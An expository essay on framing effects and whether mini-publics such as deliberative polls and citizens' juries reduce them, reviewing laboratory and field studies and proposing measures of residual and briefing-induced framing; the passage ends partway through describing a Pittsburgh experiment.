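# Whether deliberative polls and citizens' juries free public judgments from framing

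## What framing does to judgments and what deliberation is supposed to do about it

A framing effect occurs when the way a question or issue is presented changes people's judgment of it. Psychologists and pollsters have documented such effects on subjects as different as unemployment, epidemics and the rights of extremist groups. Democratic governments are supposed to respond to what the public wants, but when two wordings of a question produce opposite answers, officials can't tell which to act on.

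One proposed remedy is the mini-public, a group of citizens, usually drawn by lot, who learn about an issue, discuss it and report their views. Deliberative polls, citizens' juries and citizens' assemblies are all mini-publics. Their advocates expect people who have studied and argued about an issue to depend less on phrasing than people who answer a pollster without preparation. But someone still has to choose a mini-public's question, briefing and speakers.

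### The disease problem

The standard example of framing comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, in which the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to choose between two programs to combat an unusual disease. The disease was expected to kill 600 people in the United States. One group of 152 students read that the first program would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first program. Another 155 students read a version that described the same programs by how many would die. Under the first program, 400 people would die, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first program.

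If 200 of 600 people survive, 400 die, so the two versions describe the same programs. Both programs also save 200 people on average, since a third of 600 is 200. The difference of 50 percentage points comes from the description alone. This is a framing gap, the difference in average judgment between comparable groups who saw different frames. Each student saw only one version, so no student contradicted himself, and the inconsistency appears only in a comparison of the groups.

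Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life saved or lost counts for a little less than the one before. The word "saved" sets the reference point at 600 deaths, so people see survivors as gains, while "die" sets it at no deaths, so they see deaths as losses. Let v(x) be the subjective value of an outcome x, with v(0) = 0. Saving 200 people is worth more than a third of what saving 600 is worth (v(200) > ⅓ v(600)), so the sure program looks better than the gamble. Among losses, 400 certain deaths weigh more than two-thirds as heavily as 600 deaths (v(−400) < ⅔ v(−600)), so the gamble looks better. People also underweight moderate and high probabilities, which makes the gamble less attractive among gains and less frightening among losses.

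Fifty points is unusually large for a framing effect. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, reviewed the experiments and noted that the wording and numbers of the disease problem produce one of the strongest framing effects on record. The effect tends to disappear when people have to give a rationale for their choice, and is less likely among people who think about the decision even briefly or care strongly about the subject. In one replication, it appeared when the experimenters called the task medical research but not when they called it statistical research.

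These limits suggest that deliberation could help, since much of it consists of giving reasons. But explaining a hypothetical choice is different from arguing about policy for a weekend, and not everyone is hopeful. The political scientist Larry Bartels, whom Druckman cites, saw little reason to think that even well-informed and carefully considered opinions escape framing effects.

### Equivalency frames and issue frames

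"200 saved" and "400 die" are equivalency frames, meaning logically equivalent descriptions, as are "95% employment" and "5% unemployment". Most political framing instead uses issue frames (Druckman calls them emphasis frames), which stress one relevant consideration over others. For example, a newspaper can present a planned Ku Klux Klan rally as a matter of free speech or public safety, and readers of the two articles may well form different opinions about whether the city should allow it.

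Only equivalency frames violate preference invariance, the rule that a person's preferences should not depend on arbitrary features of the options' descriptions. Suppose a voter supports an economic program when she reads that it will produce 95% employment and opposes it when she reads that it will leave 5% unemployed. As Druckman points out, she can't defend the switch by saying that she now cares more about avoiding 5% unemployment than about securing 95% employment, because they are the same thing. But a voter who turns against the rally after reading about the risk of violence can defend her switch, because she may be right that safety outweighs speech in this case.

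The line between the two kinds is not always clear. In the mid-1970s, between 44 and 48% of Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, while about 22% would "forbid" it. That looks like an equivalency effect. But when people favor more government help for "poor people" and oppose it for "people on welfare", they may be answering two different questions, since many poor people are not on welfare.

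Two equivalency frames describe the same thing, so a remedy should reduce the framing gap between them to zero. With issue frames, nobody knows in advance how much weight speech should get against safety, and the most one can ask is that people weigh both before they decide. There is some evidence that this works. In survey experiments that Druckman reviews, Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault showed some people a free-speech frame for an extremist rally, some a frame about the risk of violence, and some both. The framing effect disappeared among people who saw both, who relied on their general principles about freedom and order. These people saw the two frames in equal amounts, however, and Druckman doubts that public debate usually provides that balance. A well-run mini-public might provide it.

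Issue frames remain a concern even when nobody is being irrational, because someone else chooses which consideration to stress. In a mini-public, the organizers make that choice. They are the people who commission, design and run the process, including whoever writes the question and the briefing.

### How the three formats run

Mini-publics began as a niche academic idea with a few university pilots, and *A Critical Analysis of Democratic Minipublics* describes an explosion in their number over about 15 years, at several levels of government. The deliberative poll has the most fixed procedure, which Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, set out in detail:

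1. The organizers draw a random sample of the population and survey it on the issue.
2. They invite the respondents to a deliberative event, typically a weekend at a single site, and send briefing material to those who accept. The briefing lays out the main arguments for and against policy proposals that are already prominent in debate among political elites. An advisory board of people with a stake in the issue usually checks it for balance and accuracy.
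3. At the event participants talk in small groups to which the organizers have assigned them at random. Trained moderators draw out the shy, restrain the talkative and make sure that the main arguments in the briefing come up.
4. Each group agrees on questions for panels of experts and policymakers, who answer them in plenary sessions. Small-group talk and plenary sessions alternate.
5. Participants answer the survey again, individually.

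Many deliberative polls also survey a control group, a separate random sample that does not deliberate, so that organizers can rule out changes caused by outside events. Participants answer the final questionnaire confidentially, and moderators do not steer them toward agreement. Fishkin (2011), in *Making Deliberative Democracy Practical*, regards this as an advantage over designs that work like a trial jury, because seeking a verdict pressures members to agree.

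A citizens' jury is smaller, often 12 to 25 people. The organizers usually select jurors to resemble the population in age, sex and similar traits, and give them a remit, which is the official question and its limits. Over several days, the jurors read background papers and hear and question witnesses. With a facilitator's help, they discuss the evidence and write joint recommendations, which need not record what each juror thought at the start or end.

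A citizens' assembly is larger, often 50 to 150 people, and meets over several weekends. Organizers commonly invite people at random and then select a balanced group from those who reply. Members spend the early weekends learning from briefing papers and expert talks, and then usually hear from advocates and affected groups. They discuss what they have heard at small tables with facilitators, draft recommendations and vote on them. The assembly sends the recommendations that pass, which may require a simple majority or something stricter, to the government or parliament that commissioned it.

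Much of this can happen online. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a Stanford platform on which more than 30,000 people deliberated between 2018 and 2025, ideally in groups of 8 to 15. Software manages the speaking queue, privately nudges quiet participants, and can suggest that they raise the arguments the group has discussed least. *Can We Deliberate Please*, a first-hand account of one such session in Democracy Journal, mentions one-minute speaking turns and a carefully balanced briefing video that introduced advocacy with phrases like "some say".

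Fishkin, who devised the deliberative poll, has named five conditions by which to judge the quality of any such discussion:

- *Information*: participants have reasonably accurate information that they consider relevant.
- *Substantive balance*: people with other perspectives answer the arguments that one side offers.
- *Diversity*: the participants include people who hold the major positions found in the public.
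- *Conscientiousness*: participants sincerely weigh the merits of the arguments.
- *Equal consideration*: participants judge an argument on its merits, whoever makes it.

Fishkin and Luskin's 2005 article gives an earlier, slightly different list. It includes comprehensiveness instead of diversity among the participants, meaning that every view with substantial public support should receive attention.

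None of the five conditions covers who words the question or decides what the issue is about. Suppose a city convenes a mini-public on the Klan rally and asks how it should protect residents. The briefing could give accurate arguments for and against a ban, a larger police presence and a different route, and reply to each one, without ever raising free speech. It would balance the arguments but contain no counter-frame, meaning a rival account of what the dispute is about. The diversity condition gives some protection, since a random sample will probably include people who see the rally as a question of speech. Researchers would have to observe the deliberations to learn whether those people bring it up, and whether the others take it seriously when the printed agenda is about policing.

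### Removal or substitution

The hopeful hypothesis is that deliberation removes frames. Participants arrive with the emphasis their newspapers and friends have given an issue. They then meet people who emphasize other things, learn facts, and have to give reasons, which should weaken the influence of any one presentation. Druckman and Nelson, in *Framing and Deliberation*, tested one part of this idea in experiments on how conversation limits the influence of elite frames. Fishkin makes the larger claim that the whole procedure of a deliberative poll represents what the public would think about an issue "under good conditions". He reports that more than two-thirds of opinion items change significantly during deliberation, and that people who become better informed are the ones whose policy views tend to change.

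That finding is evidence against participants shifting at random. It doesn't show that they have escaped a frame, because a person can learn a great deal and change her mind within one definition of an issue. A study by Vincent Price and Eun-Kyung Na, which Druckman also reviews, comes closer to showing this. They exposed citizens of Philadelphia to a framing manipulation after some had taken part in a deliberative forum. On mayoral control of schools, people who had deliberated were significantly less susceptible to the frame than people who had not, but there was no such difference on cutting the city's wage tax. So deliberation may protect people against later frames on some issues, for reasons that Price and Na could not explain. Their test also doesn't rule out that the forum supplied a frame of its own, which could be what made its members resistant to the later one.

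The rival hypothesis is frame substitution, in which deliberation weakens the frames people arrive with and introduces the one built into the process. The procedure gives some reason to suspect this. Everyone in a deliberative poll receives the same briefing, and part of the moderators' job is to get its arguments aired. People ordinarily hear about an issue from many sources with different slants, but here a single document sets the terms of the discussion for several hundred people. The political scientist Marco Barisione has called the result a "deliberative frame". The organizers also have many other decisions to make. Archon Fung identifies eight important design choices for anyone with enough money or state power to set up a mini-public.

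Organizers know about this problem and address it mainly by having their briefing materials vetted. The briefing for Tomorrow's Europe, a deliberative poll on the European Union, acknowledged that total objectivity is difficult. openDemocracy's *Did the deliberation deliver* reported that politicians from the eurosceptic Jens-Peter Bonde to the pro-EU Andrew Duff had scrutinized the text, and that its overviews of the arguments seemed well balanced. But the article also questioned whether participants had received enough information and whether the discussions were as impartial as the organizers said. Vetting by opponents guards against slanted arguments, but it is less effective against a frame that the opponents share, because neither side has a motive to object.

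Both hypotheses could be true. A weekend of reading and discussion could remove all influence of the frames people arrived with and still leave everyone with the organizers' frame. An evaluation therefore needs to measure the influence of the original frames and, separately, the influence of the organizers' frame.

### Two measures

Suppose researchers show half of a random sample one frame and the other half a rival frame before any deliberation begins. Call the framing gap at that point G₀, and call the gap between the same two halves after deliberation G₁. The share of the initial gap that discussion removes is

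R = (G₀ − G₁) / G₀.

An R of 1 means the arrival frames have no remaining effect, an R of 0 means deliberation has not changed their effect, and a negative R means the gap has grown.

Now suppose the researchers also assign the discussion groups at random to one of two briefings, which frame the issue differently, and ask everyone the same final question. Let M₁ be the average final judgment in groups that used the first briefing and M₂ the average in groups that used the second. The briefing gap is

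B = |M₁ − M₂|.

If B is 0 it made no difference to the result which briefing the organizers chose.

In an invented example, half the participants read a free-speech article and half read a public-safety article. They all rate their support for allowing a rally from 0 to 100. Some groups then deliberate with a briefing about rights and the others with a briefing about safety.

| Frame on arrival | Before | After the rights briefing | After the safety briefing |
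|---|---|---|---|
| Free speech | 65 | 70 | 40 |
| Public safety | 45 | 70 | 40 |
| Gap between the rows | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The initial gap of 20 points falls to zero under either briefing, so R = 1, a perfect score. But B = 30, which means the organizers' choice of briefing changes the result more than the newspaper article did. That choice also determines whether the mini-public supports or opposes the rally.

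An ordinary deliberative poll would reveal none of this, because it has one sample and one briefing and no record of which frame each participant arrived with. Organizers would report a gain of 15 points with the rights briefing, as average support rose from 55 to 70, and a loss of 15 with the safety briefing. A gain of 15 could also come from a process in which support rises from 65 to 80 in one half of the sample and from 45 to 60 in the other, whichever briefing the groups use. In that case B and R are both 0. If everyone ended at 55 under both briefings, which is the ideal outcome on both measures, the average would not move and the poll would seem to have had no effect. A control group that doesn't deliberate can't distinguish these cases, because it shows only what would have happened without the event, not what would have happened with a different briefing.

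Governments and researchers nonetheless give considerable weight to before-and-after shifts. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) use the shifts from four American deliberative polls, covering 65 policy proposals, as a standard for judging whether AI chatbots influence people's opinions legitimately. They argue that people can accept the process without agreeing on where it should lead. This defense is reasonable, but it depends on B being small in those polls, which before-and-after data can't establish.

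The two briefings used to measure B should contain the same facts, or the gap will reflect information as well as framing. This is easy with equivalency frames but harder with issue frames, since a briefing about policing naturally contains facts about policing. A large B shows how far the organizers could have changed the result by writing a different briefing. With issue frames, it does not show that the participants were irrational, because people who have spent a weekend on public safety may sensibly give it more weight. Members of a discussion group also influence one another, so their answers are not independent, and a good estimate of B requires many groups, not just many participants.

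## How talking with people who saw another frame changes the effect

The effect of discussion on framing is much easier to measure in a laboratory than in a mini-public, because an experimenter can decide who sees which frame and who talks to whom. Some people join unmixed groups, in which everyone has seen the same frame, and others join mixed groups, whose members have seen different ones. In most of these experiments, discussion in mixed groups reduces framing effects. The results for unmixed groups conflict, which is a problem for mini-publics because their members all read the same briefing and so resemble an unmixed group.

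### Equivalency frames

Druckman (2004), in *Political Preference Formation*, gave 580 participants four problems with equivalency frames, including a version of the disease problem. Each problem had a positive and a negative wording. Combining the two wordings with four settings produced eight conditions:

- *Control*: participants read one wording and answered alone.
- *Written counter-frame*: participants also read the opposite wording, but talked to nobody.
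- *Unmixed group*: about four people who had read the same wording talked freely for five minutes before answering.
- *Mixed group*: the same, except that members had read different wordings.

Since everyone answered four problems, Druckman could estimate how likely a person was to make "negative" choices on most of them, meaning choices that the negative wording encourages, such as the gamble in the disease problem. In the control setting this probability was .47 for people who read the negative wording and .12 for people who read the positive one, a framing gap of .35. Among people who also read the counter-frame the gap was .07, too small to distinguish statistically from zero. The reduction is

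(.35 − .07) / .35 = .80,

or 80%. This is the same calculation as R, although it compares different people whom Druckman had assigned at random, not the same people before and after. Talk in mixed groups also shrank the gap. Talk in unmixed groups shrank it less.

People who read a counter-frame also see the problem twice, which alone might make them more careful. Druckman checked this with a re-exposure test on 73 people and found almost no difference (54% against 53%). A test that small could easily miss a modest effect, but it provides no evidence that repetition explains an 80% reduction.

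He also found that people in unmixed groups were more confident in their answers than they should have been, given that those answers still depended on the wording. When three other people agree with you, their agreement feels like independent confirmation, even if all four of you have read the same slanted sentence. Firm opinions after a discussion therefore don't necessarily show that the discussion was good.

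The written counter-frame worked without any conversation, so most of the benefit here can come from information that one wording leaves out. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* offers similar evidence. Its experiments used 81 variants of the framing effect, with samples of 906 and 521 people, some recruited online and some students. They built on earlier evidence that the effect can grow, disappear or reverse depending on whether the options state only the good outcome ("200 people will be saved"), only the bad one ("400 people will not be saved"), or both. As the paper's title indicates, mismatched descriptions explain only part of the effect. Still, people who have both halves of the description have less to fill in, whether they got the second half from a written text or from another participant.

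### Issue frames

Few political disputes are between two wordings that arithmetic can show to be equivalent, so Druckman and Nelson used issue frames in their experiment on campaign finance reform, which had 261 participants. One frame presented limits on political money as a question of free speech, and the other as a question of the power of special interests. Some participants then discussed the issue in groups where everyone had seen the same frame, and some in groups that included people who had seen the other one.

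Conversation eliminated the framing effect in groups that mixed people who had read different frames, but left it roughly unchanged in groups whose members had all read the same one. People who discussed free speech with others who had also read about free speech were still influenced by what they had read.

A likely reason is that people who saw different issue frames bring up considerations that each other's frames left out. If everyone in the conversation saw the same frame, it may not occur to anyone to mention those considerations.

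A gap of zero, where R is 1, can come about in more than one way. The members of a mixed group may each have weighed free speech against special interests, which would be a success for deliberation. Or the averages may have come out equal through conformity, because the people who read about free speech deferred to the others in some groups and the others deferred to them in different groups.

When the researchers contacted participants again about ten days later, the framing effect had faded even without a conversation between the two camps. This is reassuring about reading a single newspaper article, but it offers little reassurance about mini-publics, because a deliberative poll takes its final survey at the end of the event and a citizens' assembly votes while members are still using its briefing papers. If members later drift back from a frame, the government has already received the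 official result.

### Groups that give a joint answer

Psychologists have mostly studied groups that must agree on one answer, as a citizens' jury often does. Neale, Bazerman and colleagues (1986) had people answer several problems alone, including a variant of the disease problem, and then answer them again in groups with the same framing. The groups showed a smaller framing effect than the individuals had. The researchers guessed that groups focus on what is relevant and ignore the rest, including the wording.

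Paese, Bieser and Tubbs (1993) got a different result on the disease problem. The framing effect increased, at least for the gain frame, when groups saw the same frame their members had seen alone, and it shrank when groups saw the opposite frame. Their results across four scenarios were mixed and did not match the earlier pattern.

Yaniv (2011), in *Group diversity and decision quality*, compared groups whose members had all seen the same frame with groups whose members had seen different ones. People first chose alone between a risky and a risk-free option, then considered the same or a related problem in a group. The same-frame groups became more extreme than their members had been individually, which amplified the framing effect. In the mixed groups, preferences converged and the framing effect fell to zero.

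That zero gap may be less impressive than it sounds. When a group whose members saw different frames has to give one joint answer, that answer counts for all of them, so the gap is zero by definition, even if the group chose at random. Private answers after a discussion are a stricter test, because a member who has learned nothing from the others can answer as before. Deliberative polls end with private answers, so the political scientists' experiments are a better guide to them than joint decisions are.

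### What unmixed groups talk about

In *From individual preference construction to group decisions*, Milch, Weber and colleagues (2009) recorded the reasons people gave as well as their choices. They recruited 102 participants in 34 groups of three people who already knew each other, from student clubs, university laboratories and offices in and around New York. Each person first decided one of two problems privately and wrote down their reasons. The three then met, discussed both problems with no time limit, and had to reach consensus. Each group was "predecided" on the problem its members had already decided privately and "naïve" on the other. Everyone in a group saw the same frame throughout, so all the groups were unmixed.

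The first problem was a version of the disease problem in which West Nile virus threatened 600 Columbia students. The sure program was described as protecting 200 of them or, in the loss frame, as leaving 400 infected. The alternative was a gamble with the same expected result. The table gives the percentage who chose the gamble.

| | Gain frame | Loss frame | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 50 | 80 | 30 |
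| Predecided groups | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| Naïve groups | 60 | 83 | 23 |

Among the groups, frame and choice were not significantly related, but this doesn't show that talking removed the effect. There were only 34 groups, compared with 54 individuals, and a smaller sample makes the same gap harder to detect. With predecided and naïve groups combined, 10 of 18 groups chose the gamble in the gain frame and 13 of 16 in the loss frame, a gap of about 26 percentage points. A rough 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from −4 to 56 points, so the data are compatible with no framing effect and with one almost twice as large as the individuals'. When Milch and colleagues compared groups with individuals directly, they found no significant reduction in the framing effect.

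Individuals in the gain frame wrote an average of 1.13 reasons to do with helping or saving people, and individuals in the loss frame wrote 0.57. When the same people discussed the problem in groups, the groups gave 0.63 and 0.60, so this difference almost disappeared. The groups' choices still differed by 30 points between the frames, so judging them only by how often they mentioned saving people would have wrongly suggested that they had escaped the frame. Groups in the loss frame also still wrote about illness and death more often than groups in the gain frame (0.56 references compared with 0.11).

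Certainty was the reason that mattered most. Of the 22 groups that never mentioned it in their written reasons, 20 chose the gamble, compared with only 3 of the 12 that did. Certainty came up in 8 of the 18 gain-frame groups and 4 of the 16 loss-frame groups. This is consistent with the gain frame working by making a guarantee attractive ("at least" 200 students will be safe), but the numbers are too small to establish this. Groups wrote their reasons after deciding, so some reasons may be rationalizations. But in the videotaped discussions, too, the more members spoke in favor of the certain option, the less likely the group was to gamble.

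The second problem was about money. In the delay frame, groups could have $65 immediately or wait three months for a larger sum. In the accelerate frame, they could have $75 in three months or take a smaller sum immediately. These are not strictly equivalent descriptions, though economic theory treats the choices as nearly the same. Milch and colleagues measured patience with a yearly discount factor,

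δ = (x₁ / x₂)^(1/t),

where x₁ is the amount today that people value as much as x₂ after t years. Here t is a quarter of a year, so someone who values $65 today the same as $75 in three months has a δ of (65/75)⁴, or about .56. A δ of 1 means complete patience.

Individuals averaged .54 in the delay frame and .64 in the accelerate frame, and predecided groups averaged .67 and .79. Neither difference was significant. But naïve groups averaged .94 in the delay frame, which corresponds to accepting about $66 in three months in place of $65 now, and .57 in the accelerate frame, which corresponds to accepting about $65 now in place of $75 in three months. This is a large framing effect, in the opposite direction from the one earlier studies had found in individuals. Naïve groups in the delay frame talked for seven minutes on average, compared with less than four for every other kind of group,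 and referred more often to their group's needs.

Milch and colleagues conclude from this that groups may sometimes be better off meeting a decision for the first time together, despite the usual advice to prepare. This is true if the goal is patience and the frame happens to encourage it. But their result suggests that preparing first is better for reducing dependence on the frame, because only the naïve groups' patience varied significantly with the frame. With only 15 naïve groups on this problem, it would be unwise to base the design of a mini-public on either reading. The result does show that a group can develop a framing effect that its members would not have shown alone.

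### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | Unmixed groups | Mixed groups, or groups given the opposite frame |
|---|---|---|
| Neale and colleagues | Smaller effect | Not tested |
| Paese and colleagues, disease problem | Larger effect, at least for gains | Smaller effect |
| Druckman and Nelson | Little change | No effect left |
| Druckman | Somewhat smaller effect | Smaller effect |
| Milch and colleagues, disease problem | No significant change | Not tested |
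| Yaniv | Larger effect | No effect left |

The findings in the right-hand column are consistent, while those in the middle column include every possible answer. Some of that variation is probably chance, because an experiment on joint decisions needs three or four people for every data point. The wide interval around Milch and colleagues' estimate would cover most of the other findings.

Joint decisions can also amplify a frame without anyone persuading anyone. Suppose three people vote on the original disease problem, and each chooses the gamble with probability p. The probability that at least two of them choose it is

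p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

Among Tversky and Kahneman's students, the proportion choosing the risky option was .78 in the loss frame and .28 in the gain frame. Majority voting in groups of three turns these into about .88 and .19, which widens the framing gap from 50 points to nearly 70 without anyone changing their mind. An experimenter who collected private answers from the same people would find no amplification. Majority voting can't account for every result, since Neale and colleagues also studied group decisions and found a reduced framing effect, but it is a reason not to expect joint and private answers to agree.

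The effect also depends on what someone happens to say in the discussion. Researchers who study group problem-solving classify problems by how easily a member who has the answer can demonstrate it to the others. Laughlin and Ellis (1986), whose criteria Milch and colleagues apply, say that members must share a system such as arithmetic and have enough information to find the answer. Those who can't find it must be able to recognize it when they hear it, and the person who has it needs the time and motivation to explain it. The disease problem meets these conditions, because anyone who notices that saving 200 of 600 people means letting 400 die can prove it in one sentence.

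When everyone in a group has seen the same frame, someone has to notice unprompted that the problem can be described another way. Not every group will include such a person, so results should vary with the participants, the problem and the time available. In a mixed group, half the members already have the other description in front of them, which would explain why mixed groups give more consistent results.

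It would also mean that the two kinds of frame respond to conversation for different reasons. No one can prove in one sentence that free speech matters more than the influence of special interests, so the rival frame in the campaign finance experiment could only add a consideration, and participants had to decide how much it was worth. A short conversation was enough to eliminate the gap there, which is encouraging because most political frames are of this kind. But a group whose members all saw the same frame is less likely to correct an issue frame by itself, because they can't find the missing consideration by doing arithmetic.

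### From the laboratory to the mini-public

Whether a mini-public counts as a mixed group depends on the frame. Mini-publics resemble the mixed groups in the experiments when the frames are those that members bring with them, and the experiments give good reason to expect a high R in that case.

The members have all read the same briefing, so with respect to it they are an unmixed group, however diverse they are in age, class or politics. Measuring B means comparing unmixed groups that have different frames, so the relevant laboratory results are in the middle column of the table. In those results, conversation sometimes reduces the effect of a shared frame, sometimes leaves it unchanged and sometimes strengthens it. These results do not support the assumption that discussion will reliably remove a frame that everyone shares.

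Defenders of mini-publics reply, with good reason, that a balanced briefing is supposed to contain the rival positions. It should therefore work like the written counter-frame in Druckman's experiment, which cut the gap by 80% without any discussion. If so, it doesn't matter that everyone read the same document, because everyone read both frames. I see little wrong with this argument when it is applied to equivalency frames. A briefing can deal with the problem by adding one clause, so that the same sentence reports both 95% employment and 5% unemployment.

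A briefing can counter an issue frame only if the organizers have included the right competing frame. Druckman knew what that frame was because he had written both versions, and there were only two. A dispute about campaign finance can concern free speech, special interests, the cost of elections, the advantages of incumbents or the survival of small parties, and the list has no clear end. If a briefing discusses a limit on donations only in terms of corruption, its readers are in the same position as a group whose members all saw one frame, however well it balances the arguments. The only way to check whether real briefings avoid this is to read them.

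Members can supply missing frames themselves. They know things that are not in the briefing, and they have far more opportunity to mention them over a weekend than in five minutes in a laboratory. Participants in the unmixed groups also had outside knowledge, and talking about campaign finance still didn't free them from the frame they had read, but it's quite possible that they would have thought of the other side over a weekend. However, a briefing also has more influence than a single article, because members may study it for days beforehand and the moderators of a deliberative poll make sure that its main arguments come up. We can't tell from five-minute experiments which of these differences matters more.

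The participants also differ. The median age in Milch and colleagues' experiment was 22, and most of the groups came from student clubs. Handgraaf, Milch and colleagues (2012), in *Web-conferencing as a viable method for group decision research*, tried to make wider recruitment easier by running a gain/loss framing experiment with both online and face-to-face groups. Online groups can include people more typical of working groups than college students are, and enough groups can be assembled more easily. Both advantages would help with an experiment on briefings. Many mini-publics already meet by video, so an experimenter could randomly assign online groups to different briefings without bringing anyone to a campus.

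### Whether party competition does the same job

If mixed groups reduce framing effects mainly by exposing people to a rival frame, a mini-public may be unnecessary. Leeper and Slothuus raise this objection in *Deliberation and Framing* (2018). Political parties offer rival accounts of what an issue is about, and a citizen who hears both is in much the same position as a participant in a mixed group. Experiments that show people a single frame and then measure their opinion leave out this competition, and so make the public look more easily swayed by framing than it is. On this view, ordinary politics already counters the framing effects that deliberation is meant to remedy.

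The wider literature gives them some support. In *Real, but Limited*, a meta-analysis of 138 framing experiments, Amsalem and Zoizner concluded that framing effects exist but are limited by, among other things, competition between frames. In Sniderman and Theriault's experiments on extremist rallies, the framing effect disappeared among people who saw both frames. Druckman's written counter-frame is probably the best single piece of evidence for the objection, because the people who read it had no discussion, no moderator and no experts to question.

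But the experimenters made sure that participants read the second frame, which parties can't do. A voter who follows only one party's media may never hear the other side's account in a form its supporters would recognize, or may dismiss it as soon as she sees who is speaking. A mini-public seats her with people who hold the other view and gives her a reason to listen to them for a weekend. This is an advantage over party competition, but it comes from getting people to attend to rival frames, not from discussion itself.

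Party competition also fails to give voters a rival frame when the parties agree on what an issue is about. If every major party treats drug use as a matter of policing, voters will hear competing policies on policing and little about addiction as an illness. A mini-public could be most useful in such cases, but a standard deliberative poll may not be, because its briefing presents policy proposals already prominent among political elites. The briefing will pass on the frames over which the parties compete and tend to leave out frames that no party has taken up.

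## Whether reading or talking changes people's minds

Members of a mini-public may change their minds because of the briefing, the experts or their discussion with one another. If most of the change comes from the reading and the expert sessions, the organizers influence the result more than the discussion does, and frame substitution becomes more likely. This would also be awkward for theorists who value deliberation as an exchange of reasons. In *Talking it out with others vs. deliberation within*, Landemore and Mercier list among the criticisms of deliberative democracy the claim that private reflection changes minds more than discussion does.

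An ordinary deliberative poll can't show whether reading or discussion changes people's minds, because both happen between its two surveys, as Muhlberger and Weber (2006) point out in *Lessons from the Virtual Agora Project*. Researchers have tried to separate the two by surveying people more often, randomizing the order of topics, and giving some people the reading without the discussion.

### Surveying people between the stages

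Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, tracked the opinions of an Australian citizens' jury from one stage to the next. The jury considered the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through the Queensland rainforest that had been controversial since protesters tried to stop its construction in the 1980s. Over four days, 12 randomly selected residents of the region visited the road, questioned technical and community witnesses, and wrote a report (Niemeyer and Blamey, 2005, *Deliberation in the Wilderness*). The jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase than during the formal discussion. According to Muhlberger and Weber, their knowledge also rose after the briefings and the questioning of experts, but not after the discussion.

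With only 12 jurors, these changes were not statistically reliable. The fixed order also favors whichever stage comes first, because jurors who have already changed their minds have less left to change. If they had talked for two days before meeting a witness, discussion might have shown the larger effect. The information phase also involved more than silent reading, since the jurors visited the road and questioned witnesses as a group. Goodin and Niemeyer attribute much of the change to "deliberation within", each juror's private weighing of the issue, but the questionnaires can't separate its effect from that of jurors' remarks to one another along the way. Niemeyer's own explanation is that jurors came to discount the symbolic arguments that had dominated the public dispute.

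Three later citizens' juries on wind farms, reported in *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation* (2021), produced a similar result. Jurors filled in questionnaires at the start and after separate phases of information, reflection and deliberation. The information phase, which again came first, consistently influenced opinions most, though some opinions changed in every phase. The size and direction of the changes also depended on who was on the jury. That could be an effect of talking, or different people may have reacted differently to the same evidence.

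### Randomizing the order of topics

Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, avoided the problem of order by running an experiment inside a deliberative poll. In March 2002, 132 people from in and around New Haven, Connecticut, spent a weekend considering how much passenger service the local airport should have and whether towns should share the property-tax revenue from new businesses. Eight randomly chosen small groups (64 people) discussed the airport on Saturday morning and revenue sharing in the afternoon, and the other eight (68 people) did the reverse. On Sunday everyone returned to both topics.

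Participants answered the survey by telephone at the start, then on paper after the first session and again at the end. The middle survey is the most informative because by then both halves had had the same chance to read the briefing and talk about it at home, but only one half had attended a session on any given topic.

The table shows how far opinions moved on two scales that run from −1 to 1. On the sharing scale, positive numbers mean movement away from local control and toward voluntary or state-encouraged sharing. On the airport scale, they mean movement away from expanding service and toward ending it.

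| Topic and group | First survey to middle survey | Middle survey to last survey |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue sharing, discussed first | .313 | .090 |
| Revenue sharing, discussed second | −.012 | .318 |
| Airport, discussed first | .168 | −.004 |
| Airport, discussed second | .085 | −.033 |

People who had not yet discussed revenue sharing hardly changed their views on it, although they had received the same briefing as the others. After their own session, they moved as far as the half who had discussed it first, and the two halves finished close together, at .232 and .250. On this topic, nearly all the change came from the weekend rather than from reading at home.

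On the airport, the difference between the halves at the middle survey could easily be due to chance (p = .39), and neither half moved much afterward. Farrar and colleagues conclude that most of the change on this topic came from reading and conversation before the weekend. That conclusion is less secure than the one about revenue sharing. O'Flynn and Sood warn in *What Would Dahl Say?* that people tend to answer a telephone survey less accurately than the questionnaire at the end of a deliberative poll. Both halves in New Haven switched from telephone to paper between the first two surveys, so some of the movement they shared may come from the switch. The switch affected both halves equally, so it doesn't distort the comparison between them.

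Farrar and colleagues suspect that the results differed between the two topics because people already knew more about the airport. In the year before the event, the region's main newspaper ran 74 articles on airport expansion and mentioned revenue sharing seven times. Two topics are too few to establish this, though earlier deliberative polls also tended to produce smaller changes on prominent issues. If the explanation is right, a mini-public changes opinions most on the subjects its members have heard least about, where the organizers' frame also has the fewest competing frames.

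Organizers choose the order of topics, and O'Flynn and Sood cite the New Haven results as evidence that this order may affect people's final opinions. Over the whole weekend, opinion on the airport moved by .164 among those who discussed it first and by .051 among the rest. This is weak evidence, because the difference of .113 has a standard error of about .11.

However, each session in the New Haven experiment combined small-group discussion with questions to a panel of experts and advocates, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. It shows that reading at home did not produce the change on revenue sharing, but the experts could have produced most of it.

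### Reading alone compared with reading and talking

Muhlberger and Weber compared discussion with solitary thought, which the New Haven study had not done. In July 2004 they brought 568 Pittsburgh residents to a university campus for one-day events about the city's public schools. Participants spent 40 minutes reading about the policies under consideration. For the next 90 minutes, some discussed the policies face to face, some did so online, and some thought about them alone. Participants repeated the sequence in the afternoon and then took a survey that included 12 factual questions.

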